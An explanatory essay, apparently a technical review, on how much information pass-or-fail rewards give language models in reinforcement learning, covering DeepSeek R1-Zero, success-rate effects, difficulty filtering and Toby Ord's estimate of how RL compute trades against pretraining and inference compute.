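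With these few bits, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 71.0%, the figure that *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats.) The AIME problems were public before DeepSeek finished collecting its pretraining text, and although the company filtered out matching passages, some may have remained. A Chinese olympiad written after DeepSeek had collected that text is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, against 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the assistant built from the same base model.

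The 5.3 million bits amount to about 1 bit for every 126,000 of the model's 671 billion parameters. The 44 trillion bits from pretraining had left the score at 15.6%, so the ratio of bits is a poor guide to the ratio of gains, at least on the skill that the RL targeted. Some of the gain came from longer answers. Both the score and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length cap, so the finished model uses more inference compute on each problem than the base model did.

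The true number of bits is probably well below 5.3 million. The 16 attempts at a question share one correct answer. If the checker looks only at the final answer, there are at most 17 possible results, because either one of up to 16 different answers is right or none is. The 16 rewards together hold at most log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits. If every question worked this way, the total would be at most about 1.4 million bits. Coding questions don't work this way, since many different programs can pass the same tests. Repetition also lowers the total, because the run went through its questions 1.6 times and a reward is easier to predict on a second visit.

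DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. Two yes-or-no rewards can provide up to 2 bits per episode, double the limit for one. But once the model uses the markers every time, the second reward is certain and provides no information.

### Why only the rewards count

The proof in *sft v rl* covers one attempt at one question. The same reasoning extends to a whole training run if we imagine replaying the run.

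1. Start with the base model, the training program, the list of questions and the random numbers that the program used to sample tokens. Together these fix the first batch of attempts, word for word.
2. Add the rewards for that batch. The attempts and the rewards fix the update, and so the new weights.
3. The new weights, the next questions and the next random numbers fix the second batch of attempts. Add its rewards, and continue to the end.

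The rewards are the only thing that enters from outside along the way. A run with N pass-or-fail rewards has 2ᴺ possible lists of rewards, so it can end in at most 2ᴺ different models, and N bits are enough to single one out. In symbols,

I(final weights; W | starting materials) ≤ H(R₁, …, R_N | starting materials) ≤ N

where I is mutual information, H is entropy, R₁ to R_N are the rewards, and W is whatever the training should teach, such as the right answers to the questions.

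Someone with the starting materials and identical hardware could rebuild the final R1-Zero model from the rewards alone, which would fill about 670 kilobytes, or twice that if the rewards for using the markers are included. Rebuilding the base model the same way would take the training text, which would fill about 5.5 terabytes even when compressed to 3 bits per token.

This limit doesn't count the information in the questions. DeepSeek's mathematics questions average 122 tokens, so at 3 bits per token, one question contains about 370 bits, far more than its 16 rewards do. Most of this information never reaches the weights, because the policy gradient trains the model only on the tokens it writes. Some can get through when an attempt restates the question.

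### The objection that the gradient is a long vector

A pass/fail reward adds at most one bit to an update, even one that changes billions of weights, because the training software could compute both possible updates before the checker runs. If V is the sum of the gradients over the tokens in the attempt and the baseline is 0.25, a pass gives an update of 0.75 × V and a failure gives −0.25 × V. V is the same in both cases, so the reward only selects which of the two updates to apply.

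The objection is partly right, because Shannon's measure ignores the work needed to use information. Decrypting a file adds no information for someone who already holds the file and the key, yet it makes the contents readable. A separate measure, V-information, covers what a learner with limited computing power can use. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on problems with checkable answers, measures the gap between delivered and usable information as a number of extra checks.

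Similarly, in RL the base model may already contain a method that solves a problem but use it in only a few attempts out of a hundred. Rewarding those attempts makes the method more common, so the score can rise a great deal while the model receives little new information. The 1-bit limit applies to new information, not to how much the model's behaviour can change.

### Episodes that include outside text

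The replay argument requires that nothing except the rewards enters the run from outside, which is true when the model only writes text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes this case. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. The model could have predicted the result of each step, whereas a new screen in a video game can show something it couldn't have predicted. The only new information comes at the end, when the checker returns 1 or 0. According to DeepSeek's paper, DeepSeek-R1 cannot use search engines or calculators, and R1-Zero's training was also text-only, so the tally above holds.

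It does not hold for an agent that runs programs and searches the web, because replaying such an episode would also require a log of everything the tools returned. If an agent wrote a million tokens and its tools returned another 50,000 at 3 bits each, the tool text would hold 150,000 bits, compared with 1 bit for the reward.

Training software usually excludes tool output from the policy gradient because the model did not write it. Information in that output can still reach the weights through what the model writes next. For example, suppose an agent calls a function with two arguments, and the error message shows that it needs three. If the agent corrects the call and the tests pass, the update makes the three-argument call more likely, although neither the base model nor the reward contained the correct number of arguments.

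Learning still depends on the reward, because with a constant advantage the updates cancel on average whether or not the agent used tools. But in these episodes, the number of rewards no longer limits how much the model can learn.

This matters for Ord's ratios because his figure for million-token episodes comes from agentic tasks, where models rely on tools. His ratio of 30,000 for text-only reasoning is therefore better supported than his 3 million for agents.

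### Ord's own caveats

Ord presents his numbers as upper limits. A model may receive less information than the limit and learn less than it receives, so a higher limit for one kind of training does not guarantee that the model learns more from it. He also notes that developers can give more than 1 bit per episode, for instance by awarding partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

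His last caveat is that some bits are more useful than others, which favours RL. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty discussion-board comment almost never matters. R1-Zero's results are consistent with this. He writes that these points together leave room for the argument to carry "a lot less weight" than it first seems to.

He still thinks a millionfold gap probably has practical effects, and he expects mainly narrower abilities. The essay does not convert bits into performance. Finding how much RL compute would match a given increase in pretraining requires comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of each.

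## How the success rate limits what a reward can teach (autumn 2025)

Ord's ratios credit every pass-or-fail episode with a full bit, but on tasks that a model nearly always fails the figure is far lower. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, worked out how much lower in autumn 2025. He split information efficiency into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

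A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the unit developers use to count training compute. A sample is one token in pretraining and one episode in RL. The first factor accounts for episode length, which drives Ord's ratios. The second depends on the success rate p, the probability that the model's attempt earns the reward.

Patel kept the formulas simple by assuming an answer one token long. A model that sees the right answer gains −log₂ p bits, the surprisal of that answer. A model that finds out only whether its own answer was right gains at most the entropy of the verdict:

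H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Success rate p | Bits from seeing the answer, −log₂ p | Bits from "right" or "wrong", H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row applies to an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens. The answer contains about 92,000 times as many bits as the verdict at that point, and 82 times as many once the success rate reaches 1%.

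The shortfall in bits per sample and the length of episodes both reduce the information RL provides per token. With 10,000 tokens per episode and a 1% success rate, RL yields about 8 millionths of a bit per token, and Ord's 30,000-fold gap with pretraining grows to about 370,000-fold.

### The logarithmic scale

On an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, the two formulas look evenly matched because their curves cross at p = 0.5. Patel redrew them with p on a logarithmic scale. The verdict carries more than half a bit only when p is between 0.11 and 0.89. That range covers 78% of the ordinary axis but only 18% of a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 in 100,000.

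The redrawing assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of compute. Patel took this assumption from scaling laws, which relate a model's compute to its loss but do not directly give a success rate. Some of his readers replied that it is each tenfold fall in the error rate, 1 − p, that takes the same amount of compute, at least for models that are already good. On that view, going from 90% to 99% takes as much compute as going from 0 to 90%. Most of the climb to 90% would then be inside the productive band, and rewards would give the model little information at the end of training instead of the beginning.

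RL also starts from a pretrained model. The base model for R1-Zero scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, and at that success rate a right-or-wrong reward carries about 0.62 bits. The information depends on the success rate on each problem, so the average can overstate it. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% but gets no information from the rewards.

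### Correcting the comparison

According to the last row of the table, the verdict provides three times as much information as the answer. That is impossible, because anyone who sees the answer can check whether a guess matched it.

The mistake lies in comparing one outcome with an average. The value −log₂ p is what the model gains if the answer it gave probability p turns out to be right. If another answer turns out to be right, the model gains that answer's surprisal instead. The expected gain from seeing the answer is therefore the entropy of the whole set of possible answers:

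H(answer) = Σᵢ pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ) = H(p) + (1 − p) × H(other answers)

Here p is the probability that the model's guess is right. The first term is the information the verdict gives. The second is the information about which other answer is right, which matters only when the guess is wrong.

With two options, the second term is zero. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 on a true-or-false question, seeing the answer provides 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten, or 0.47 bits on average. A verdict on the guess "true" provides the same average. With three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while a verdict on the most likely option provides 1 bit.

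| Probability that the guess is right | Verdict only | Answer, 2 options | Answer, 100,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes that all the other options are equally likely, which gives the largest possible value, and the whole table assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. The correction strengthens Patel's general point, because seeing the answer never gives less information than a verdict, and with many plausible answers it gives several times more even at p = 0.5.

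### What a one-in-a-million success is worth

In autumn 2025, Rishabh Agarwal, an AI researcher, objected to treating every reward as one bit. He argued that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming one that the model finds in one attempt out of ten. The surprisal of each success supports his argument, since it is about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000) for the rare solution and 3.3 bits for the common one.

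But the model has to find the rare solution first. In a million attempts, it can expect one success, which provides 20 bits, and 999,999 failures, which together provide about 1.4 bits. The average is 0.00002 bits per attempt, which matches the entropy formula. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write ten billion tokens to gain 21 bits.

If an expert writes out the same solution, the model can get the 20 bits from a single example. Ahmad Beirami, another researcher in the exchange, used this to explain why good examples are most useful where successes are rarest. The advantage disappears if the examples come from the model's own successful attempts, because the attempts needed to find them must then be counted too.

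The update may not use all 20 bits either. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is +0.94 whether the true success rate is one in 16 or one in a million. Some of the extra information can still reach the weights through the text of the successful attempt, since a rare solution probably contains unlikely tokens, which produce larger gradients.

### Memorising a random number

The memorisation experiment in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* shows how much low success rates can slow down learning. The table gives the number of episodes each learner needed.

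| Possible values | Sees the value | Gets "right" or "wrong" | Gets a score for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | over 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | over 10,000 |

Guessing at random with no memory of earlier misses takes N attempts on average, where N is the number of possible values. The learner needed between 1.2 and 1.9 times as many, so it did worse than random guessing. The post concludes that it did slightly better, because the curve it fits to the third column is proportional to N^0.89.

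The post also counts each verdict as 1 bit. With 100 possible values, the answer holds 6.6 bits, so this count predicts a gap of less than sevenfold, but the measured gap was about 65-fold. The verdict on a first blind guess has an entropy of 0.08 bits, which predicts an 82-fold gap, much closer to the measurement.

A reward that scores how close an answer is to the target holds more information than one that only marks it right or wrong, yet it produced by far the slowest learning. The post attributes this to the learner settling for partial credit near the target, but did not test that explanation.

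These results come from one task on small neural networks. The post reports 60 runs, although three methods at three sizes with ten random seeds each would make 90. It also reports 120 runs of the task on language models, of which only 3 succeeded. None of the 3 successful runs had access to the answer, so the failures probably reflect the training settings and provide little evidence about RL.

### Noisy updates at low success rates

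Low success rates also make training erratic. Most batches of attempts at a very hard task contain no success. Occasionally a batch contains one, and the update shifts the weights sharply towards whatever text that attempt contained.

Suppose the model makes 512 attempts per step, as R1-Zero did, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. About 60% of the batches will contain no success. More generally, if the model makes n attempts, the number of successes varies from batch to batch by a typical fraction of

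√((1 − p) / (n × p))

of its average. For 512 attempts this is 4% at p = 0.5, 44% at p = 0.01 and 140% at p = 0.001. Cutting the variation to 10% takes 100 attempts at p = 0.5 but 9,900 at p = 0.01. The attempts also differ in their wording, which adds further noise.

Grouping attempts by question does not remove the problem. With 16 attempts per question and a 1% success rate, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and the compute used to generate them is wasted.

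Patel pointed out that pretraining has the reverse problem, because late in the run the unpredictable details in the text obscure what the model could still learn.

### The best range of success rates

The entropy of the verdict peaks at p = 0.5, and so does its variance, p(1 − p). The variance matters because it limits how much one update can improve the model. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, start from the fact that a small step along the gradient raises the expected reward J by an amount proportional to the squared length of that gradient. They then show, under an assumption about uncorrelated terms, that

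‖∇J‖² ≤ E‖Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ)‖² × p(1 − p)

where E is an average over the model's attempts. The first factor on the right measures how strongly the weights affect the model's choice of tokens. The second is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the limit on improvement is 25 times lower for the harder question.

Actual progress can fall even faster. In a toy model where a single weight θ sets the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient is p(1 − p) and the gain from a step is proportional to its square. A step at p = 0.01 gains about 640 times less than a step at p = 0.5.

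GRPO, the policy gradient method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Foster and colleagues show that this removes p(1 − p) from the limit. They also note that several attempts to replicate R1-Zero worked much better without the division. The division adds no information to the rewards, and it amplifies the noise in a rare success along with the signal.

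LILO, their method, picks questions near the middle of the range:

1. Draw four times as many questions as the next step needs.
2. Have the model attempt each one eight times, and estimate p.
3. Train on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p).

In five experiments on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, LILO reached the ordinary method's best test accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps, and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. In one set-up it generated four times as much text, which added 27% to the time per step because generating text had taken only 20 of the original 220 seconds. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the extra text would probably add much more time.

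Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared different ranges of success rate in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 16 attempts per question, discarded questions whose measured success rate fell outside a chosen range, and drew new ones until the batch was full.

| Success rates kept | Average score on five mathematics tests |
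|---|---|
| All questions | 26.3 |
| Above 0, below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

Removing only the easy questions or only the hard ones gave scores between 23.8 and 25.9, worse than no filter. The scores for the three narrowest bands are too close to separate, since one extra AIME problem would raise the average by about 0.7 points. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less from the 0.3 to 0.7 band, rising from 39.6 to 41.8.

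The narrowest band needed the fewest updates but took longer overall, because the model had to attempt many more questions to fill each batch. This is partly because p is estimated from only 16 attempts. If a question's true success rate is 0.5, its measured rate falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only 55% of the time, but between 0.3 and 0.7 about 92% of the time.

Bae and colleagues also offer a proof that the best success rate, p, is one half. They measure how far the current model is from the ideal one, given a penalty β for moving away from the starting model, and state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This bound holds only approximately, and only when β is large. At β = 1 and p = 0.5, their exact formula gives 0.120, below the stated minimum of 0.125. The exact distance peaks at p = 0.42 when β is 1 and at p = 0.10 when β is 0.1. The theory therefore favours intermediate success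 rates but not one half specifically, and the experiments fit that weaker claim.

A middling success rate does not guarantee that a question is worth training on. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin someone has just flipped landed heads. The model is right half the time, so their method gives the question the highest possible score, even though the model can learn nothing from it. The method also barely improved a model that had already been through heavy RL, even though plenty of questions with middling success rates remained.

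### Task ordering, self-play and stronger base models

As a model improves during training, questions that start at p = 0.5 drift towards 1 and stop teaching it anything. This is why Patel considers ordering tasks by difficulty often essential in RL, though it does little for pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a theoretical case for this ordering by comparing the samples needed for a whole sequence of tasks with those needed for the last task alone. It assumes that the tasks get harder by a constant factor and that the model can learn the early ones only roughly.

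*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) sorts problems by how many attempts the model needs to get its first success. Problems that take 33 to 256 attempts are called "frontier", and those still unsolved after 256 are called "beyond". At a success rate of 1 in 256, a group of 16 attempts has only a 6% chance of including a success, so even frontier problems often contribute nothing to training.

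Suitable questions can also run out. When LILO's training accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems approached 95%, the method could no longer find enough questions with middling success rates, so its developers doubled the pool it searched.

Self-play, which keeps the chance of winning near one half, also works without an opponent. *Absolute Zero* (2025) adapts it to language models by having one model both propose coding tasks and solve them. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, then changed the proposer's reward to

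1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Final accuracy fell by 2%. R-Zero, another self-play system, had used the same kind of reward with good results, so Chae and colleagues attribute its gains to other parts of the system. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises that reward for measuring only how uncertain the solver is, which is a poor guide to whether a problem would teach it to use tools.

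A stronger base model raises the success rate before RL begins. An increase from 0.1% to 10% raises the information in a pass-or-fail verdict from 0.011 bits to 0.47, about 41 times as much. Longer reasoning can also raise the success rate, but it uses more tokens per episode. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a model working through a long task with tools, so developers add a stage called mid-training, which is next-token training on text that resembles the behaviour they want. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees with Patel that RL needs a workable success rate first, and argues that mid-training has become more important because developers now use RL on harder tasks.

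## An exchange rate read from OpenAI's charts (autumn 2025)

Counting bits does not measure how much a model's scores improve for a given amount of compute. In October 2025, a month after his essay on bits, Ord tried to estimate this in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI had published. He concluded that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to produce the gain that developers used to get from 100 times more pretraining compute. Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

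None of the charts compares RL with pretraining directly. Ord therefore compared each of them with inference compute, the compute a trained model spends answering, which grows with the number of tokens it writes. If all three give straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis, the growth needed for an equal gain follows two power laws:

inference growth = (pretraining growth)ᵃ

RL growth = (inference growth)ᵇ

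Combining them gives RL growth = (pretraining growth)ᵃᵇ. Ord put a at 1.5 and b at 2, so a 100-fold increase in pretraining matches a 1,000-fold increase in inference or a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL. The value of b comes from OpenAI's charts, and a comes from older work on board games and code generation.

### Reinforcement learning against inference in o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 post that announced o1, contains two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises with the compute used for RL in the left chart and with the compute o1 used to think at test time in the right chart. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

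Ord judged that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. A fuller version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), includes a copy of the charts with the relative compute marked, which confirms the range. Oxford's research archive lists the preprint as "Not peer reviewed". OpenAI also reprinted the two charts in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) as evidence that more compute of either kind consistently improved o1. The absolute amounts of compute are still missing, but the ratios are enough to calculate a slope.

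On Ord's reading, 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. He describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. Going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases in compute, so Ord equates a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute with a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

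The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A rise of 33 percentage points over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points per step. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.64 steps, and 10³·⁶⁴ is about 4,300. The ratio of the slopes is 30 to 16.5, so b is about 1.8.

Percentage points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale, because a score cannot pass 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), where p is accuracy, and if accuracy follows a standard S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by 3.94. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from 20% to 80%, which multiplies them by 16. RL compute would therefore have to grow about 11,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. On this scale b is 2.02, so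 Ord's round number is almost exact.

The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the dots. If the RL curve rose by 30 points instead of 33, the answer calculated in percentage points would be 10,000-fold, and if it rose by 36, about 2,200-fold. The top of the inference curve is also uncertain. OpenAI's table gives o1 74.4% on the 2024 AIME at its maximal test-time setting. If the right-hand chart ends there instead of at 80%, b falls to about 1.65 in percentage points or 1.8 in log-odds.

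A bigger difficulty is that the two charts may not separate the effects of the two kinds of compute. Models tend to write longer answers as RL proceeds, as R1-Zero did, and OpenAI's charts do not give the length of o1's answers at each stage of training. If the answers tripled in length over the range of the left-hand chart, the extra length alone would account for about 14 of the 33 points, at the slope of the right-hand chart. RL at a fixed answer length would then have a lower slope than the chart suggests, and b would be above 3.

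One could also credit those points to RL, since it taught the model to use longer answers. Ord had earlier compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. At equal answer length, the reasoning model scored only slightly higher. Most of its gain came from answers about 30 times longer, which the older model could not use productively. He counts RL and inference separately because a developer pays for RL once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model.

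The inference slope has more support than the RL slope, for which Ord had training curves from one company on one kind of exam. He found the same climb from 20% to 80% as inference increased a hundredfold for Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the AIME, and roughly the same climb for several OpenAI reasoning models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. He notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

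### Checks on o3 and GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI showed a second training curve in its launch video for o3, using a different version of the AIME. It covers three tenfold steps of o1's training and one more for o3, and Ord reads a rise from about 26% to 88% over the four. He takes this as some confirmation of the 10,000-fold rule. The same arithmetic as before gives:

| Chart | Rise in accuracy | RL growth for 20% to 80%, in percentage points | RL growth for 20% to 80%, in log-odds |
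|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | 33% to 66% over 100× | 4,300× | 11,000× |
| o1 and o3, April 2025 | 26% to 88% over 10,000× | 7,400× | 4,500× |

All four results are within a factor of about 2.5 of one another. If 100 times more inference produces the same climb, b is between 1.8 and 2.0. The second chart is the better evidence because it covers the whole range that the rule describes, without extrapolation.

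The compute axis of the second chart is ambiguous, and the presenters explained nothing beyond what the chart showed. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* independently read the same chart and found a score of around 25% at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. It concluded that the axis "most likely" shows RL compute alone, since a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would do very badly on the AIME. Epoch AI also cautions that outsiders do not know how OpenAI counts training compute for reasoning models, and says it knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training.

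OpenAI (2025) disclosed one ratio for o3, a tenfold step in training compute. Its launch post says the company had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". But o3 also used more reasoning per problem. If OpenAI tested it that way for the training curve, part of the last rise came from inference, and RL's own slope would again be lower than the chart suggests.

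Ord then checked the rule against charts of accuracy at different amounts of inference. If 10 times more RL improves accuracy as much as √10 (about 3.2) times more inference, o3 should reach any given score with about a third of the inference that o1 needs. He measured the horizontal gap between the two curves and found that it was roughly threefold.

That gap may be a ratio of costs rather than tokens. OpenAI's launch post puts its charts of o1 and o3 under the heading "Cost vs performance", and Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks model prices, recorded that o3 was a bit cheaper per token than o1. If o3's tokens cost two-thirds as much as o1's, a threefold saving in cost is only a twofold saving in tokens. Ten times more RL would then be equivalent to only twice as much inference, and b would be 3.3.

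Ord also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. He found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This fits OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), which claims that GPT-5 does better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, meaning that o3 uses two to five times as many.

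The post gives no figure for the RL compute behind GPT-5. Ord writes that the gap "would fit the expected pattern" if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. He infers the compute from the gap, so the comparison is not evidence for the rule. A better base model or better training data could have produced the same saving with much less extra RL.

| Comparison | What OpenAI disclosed about compute | What outsiders inferred |
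|---|---|---|
| o1 during training | A 100-fold range, from relative labels on one copy of the chart | The accuracy at each end |
| o1 and o3 during training | Ten times more training compute for o3 | That the axis counts only RL |
| o1 against o3 at equal scores | The same tenfold step | That the threefold gap is in tokens |
| o3 against GPT-5 at equal scores | Nothing about RL compute | That RL compute grew tenfold |

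Ord had no training curves for companies other than OpenAI. He argues that their base models and reasoning models are roughly as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting notably more from RL. This is weak evidence, because a company with a better slope might have spent less on RL.

### Pretraining against inference

Ord based a, the exponent that links pretraining to inference, on two earlier studies. He reports that both found a 1,000-fold increase in inference to be worth a 100-fold increase in training, though neither study states it quite that way.

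Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their two sides first. He chose it because the board can be any size and the rules are simple to program. He trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. He saved 2,800 snapshots, played them against one another and gave each an Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. In the range where extra compute helps, ten times more training compute added about 500 points. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three.

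An AlphaZero agent also uses compute when it plays, because it searches ahead before each move. Jones varied this search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9 × 9 board and found which combinations of training and search gave equal strength. For each tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut search compute about 15-fold, down to a minimum of one position.

A 100-fold increase in training is therefore equivalent to about a 225-fold (15²) increase in search. This gives *a* ≈ 1.18, well below Ord's 1.5. With *b* = 2, it implies RL growth of about 50,000-fold, compared with 1,000,000-fold using Ord's value.

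The Hex result is also a flawed stand-in for pretraining, because AlphaZero's training is RL through self-play. Jones found that ten times more RL compute had the same effect as 15 times more search. For o1, Ord reads a tenfold increase in RL as equivalent to only three times more inference. A plausible reason for the difference is that AlphaZero learns from a detailed target for every position, rather than only from one outcome per episode.

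*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Neumann and Gros, who found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago, like those in Hex, rise with the logarithm of training compute. This supports the straight line on a logarithmic axis but doesn't show whether the 15-for-10 trade holds outside Hex.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an Epoch AI report, considers five ways to trade compute between training and inference: varying the balance between a model's size and its training data, removing unneeded weights (pruning), searching ahead in games, drawing many answers and keeping the best, and asking for a chain of reasoning. It uses these to estimate how much extra inference compute could make up for a given reduction in training compute.

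| Kind of task | Training saved | Extra inference needed | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10× | 10× to 100× | 1 to 2 |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or separable parts | about 100× | 100× to 1,000× | 1 to 1.5 |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000× to 10,000× | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | roughly 1.25 to 2 |

Ord's 1,000-fold figure is the top of the range in the middle row. In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he summarised the same two studies more loosely, writing that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining. That again puts *a* between 1 and 2, and his value of 1.5 is the middle of that range.

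The results behind the table vary a good deal. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex analysis and found that weak agents needed slightly more than 40 times as much search to cut training by a factor of 10. Near perfect play the trade almost reversed, and about 13 times as much search replaced 40 times as much training. For AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs and submits the best ten, about 28 times as much inference cut training by a factor of 10, an exponent of 1.45. If the system may submit any number of programs, Villalobos and Atkinson's fitted curve gives exactly Ord's exponent of 1.5 near perfect accuracy, where 1,000,000 times as much inference replaces 10,000 times as much training. They have low confidence in this curve because they extrapolated it well beyond their data.

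The report appeared in July 2023, more than a year before o1. It gives no exchange rate for chains of reasoning, the kind of compute that the inference axis in OpenAI's charts measures. It found little data on how these chains scale, and it treats the technique as something a user either applies or does not. It also predicts that each exchange will run out after one or two tenfold steps, and combinations of techniques after two or three. Replacing 100 times more training with 1,000 times more inference is near the limit of what the report describes as possible.

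*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) provides a check using newer language models. It groups models by training compute and compares the tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

This gap is a factor of about 14 (1.6 million divided by 111,300), or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost the same as the Hex figure. Ruiloba Portilla instead describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. He counted tokens, which suits Ord's chain because Ord asks how much longer a given model has to think. The ratio would be smaller in compute, because a larger model usually uses more compute per token.

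His comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the groups contain models of different ages, and the newer ones may have had better data and more RL as well as more compute. He also found that every group of models stops improving beyond some number of tokens, so a smaller model cannot always match a larger one by thinking longer.

### Multiplying the exponents

The millionfold figure is an estimate based on charts without absolute numbers and on studies of other systems. Ord calls it "an educated guess". The table sets b to 2 and varies a. An error of 0.25 in a then changes the answer by a factor of 10, because a is multiplied in the exponent by 2 for the two tenfold steps in a 100-fold increase, and by 2 again for b.

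| Value of a | Where it comes from | RL growth that matches 100× pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end for reasoning tasks in Villalobos and Atkinson | 10,000× |
| 1.18 | Jones on Hex | 50,000× |
| 1.5 | Ord's choice, the high end for reasoning tasks | 1,000,000× |
| 2 | High end for most language tasks in Villalobos and Atkinson | 100,000,000× |

Taking b as 1.8, the lower end of the chart readings, would reduce Ord's figure from a million to about 250,000. The two published measurements closest to what he needed, in Hex and on GPQA Diamond, point to an a of about 1.2 and a result nearer to 50,000. That is still a very poor exchange rate, and other researchers have since proposed different rates from different data.

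Multiplying the exponents also assumes that all the lines stay straight over the whole range. On the AIME they cannot, because at 30 points per tenfold step, 1,000 times more inference would take a model from 20% to 110%. If the line is straight in log-odds instead, the same increase in inference multiplies the odds by 64 and takes the model to 94%. That gain covers nearly the whole range of scores on one exam, so testing the millionfold claim would take a series of harder benchmarks, each with its own slope.

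The training curves cover a 10,000-fold range, a hundredth of the millionfold growth in the claim. Ord estimated in October 2025 that total RL compute had already grown about a millionfold from a tiny starting point, while at most doubling total training compute. By his exchange rate, the industry had therefore gained about one GPT generation's worth of progress through RL. Another millionfold increase would raise total training compute far more, because RL would by then make up most of it.

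Ord also wrote that the poor scaling "fits with" his earlier finding that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But a constant shortfall would not change the slope, so explaining the exponent of 3 this way would require a shortfall that widens as training grows. If gains depended only on the total bits received, bits per FLOP would have to fall by a factor of 100 for every 1,000-fold increase in RL compute.

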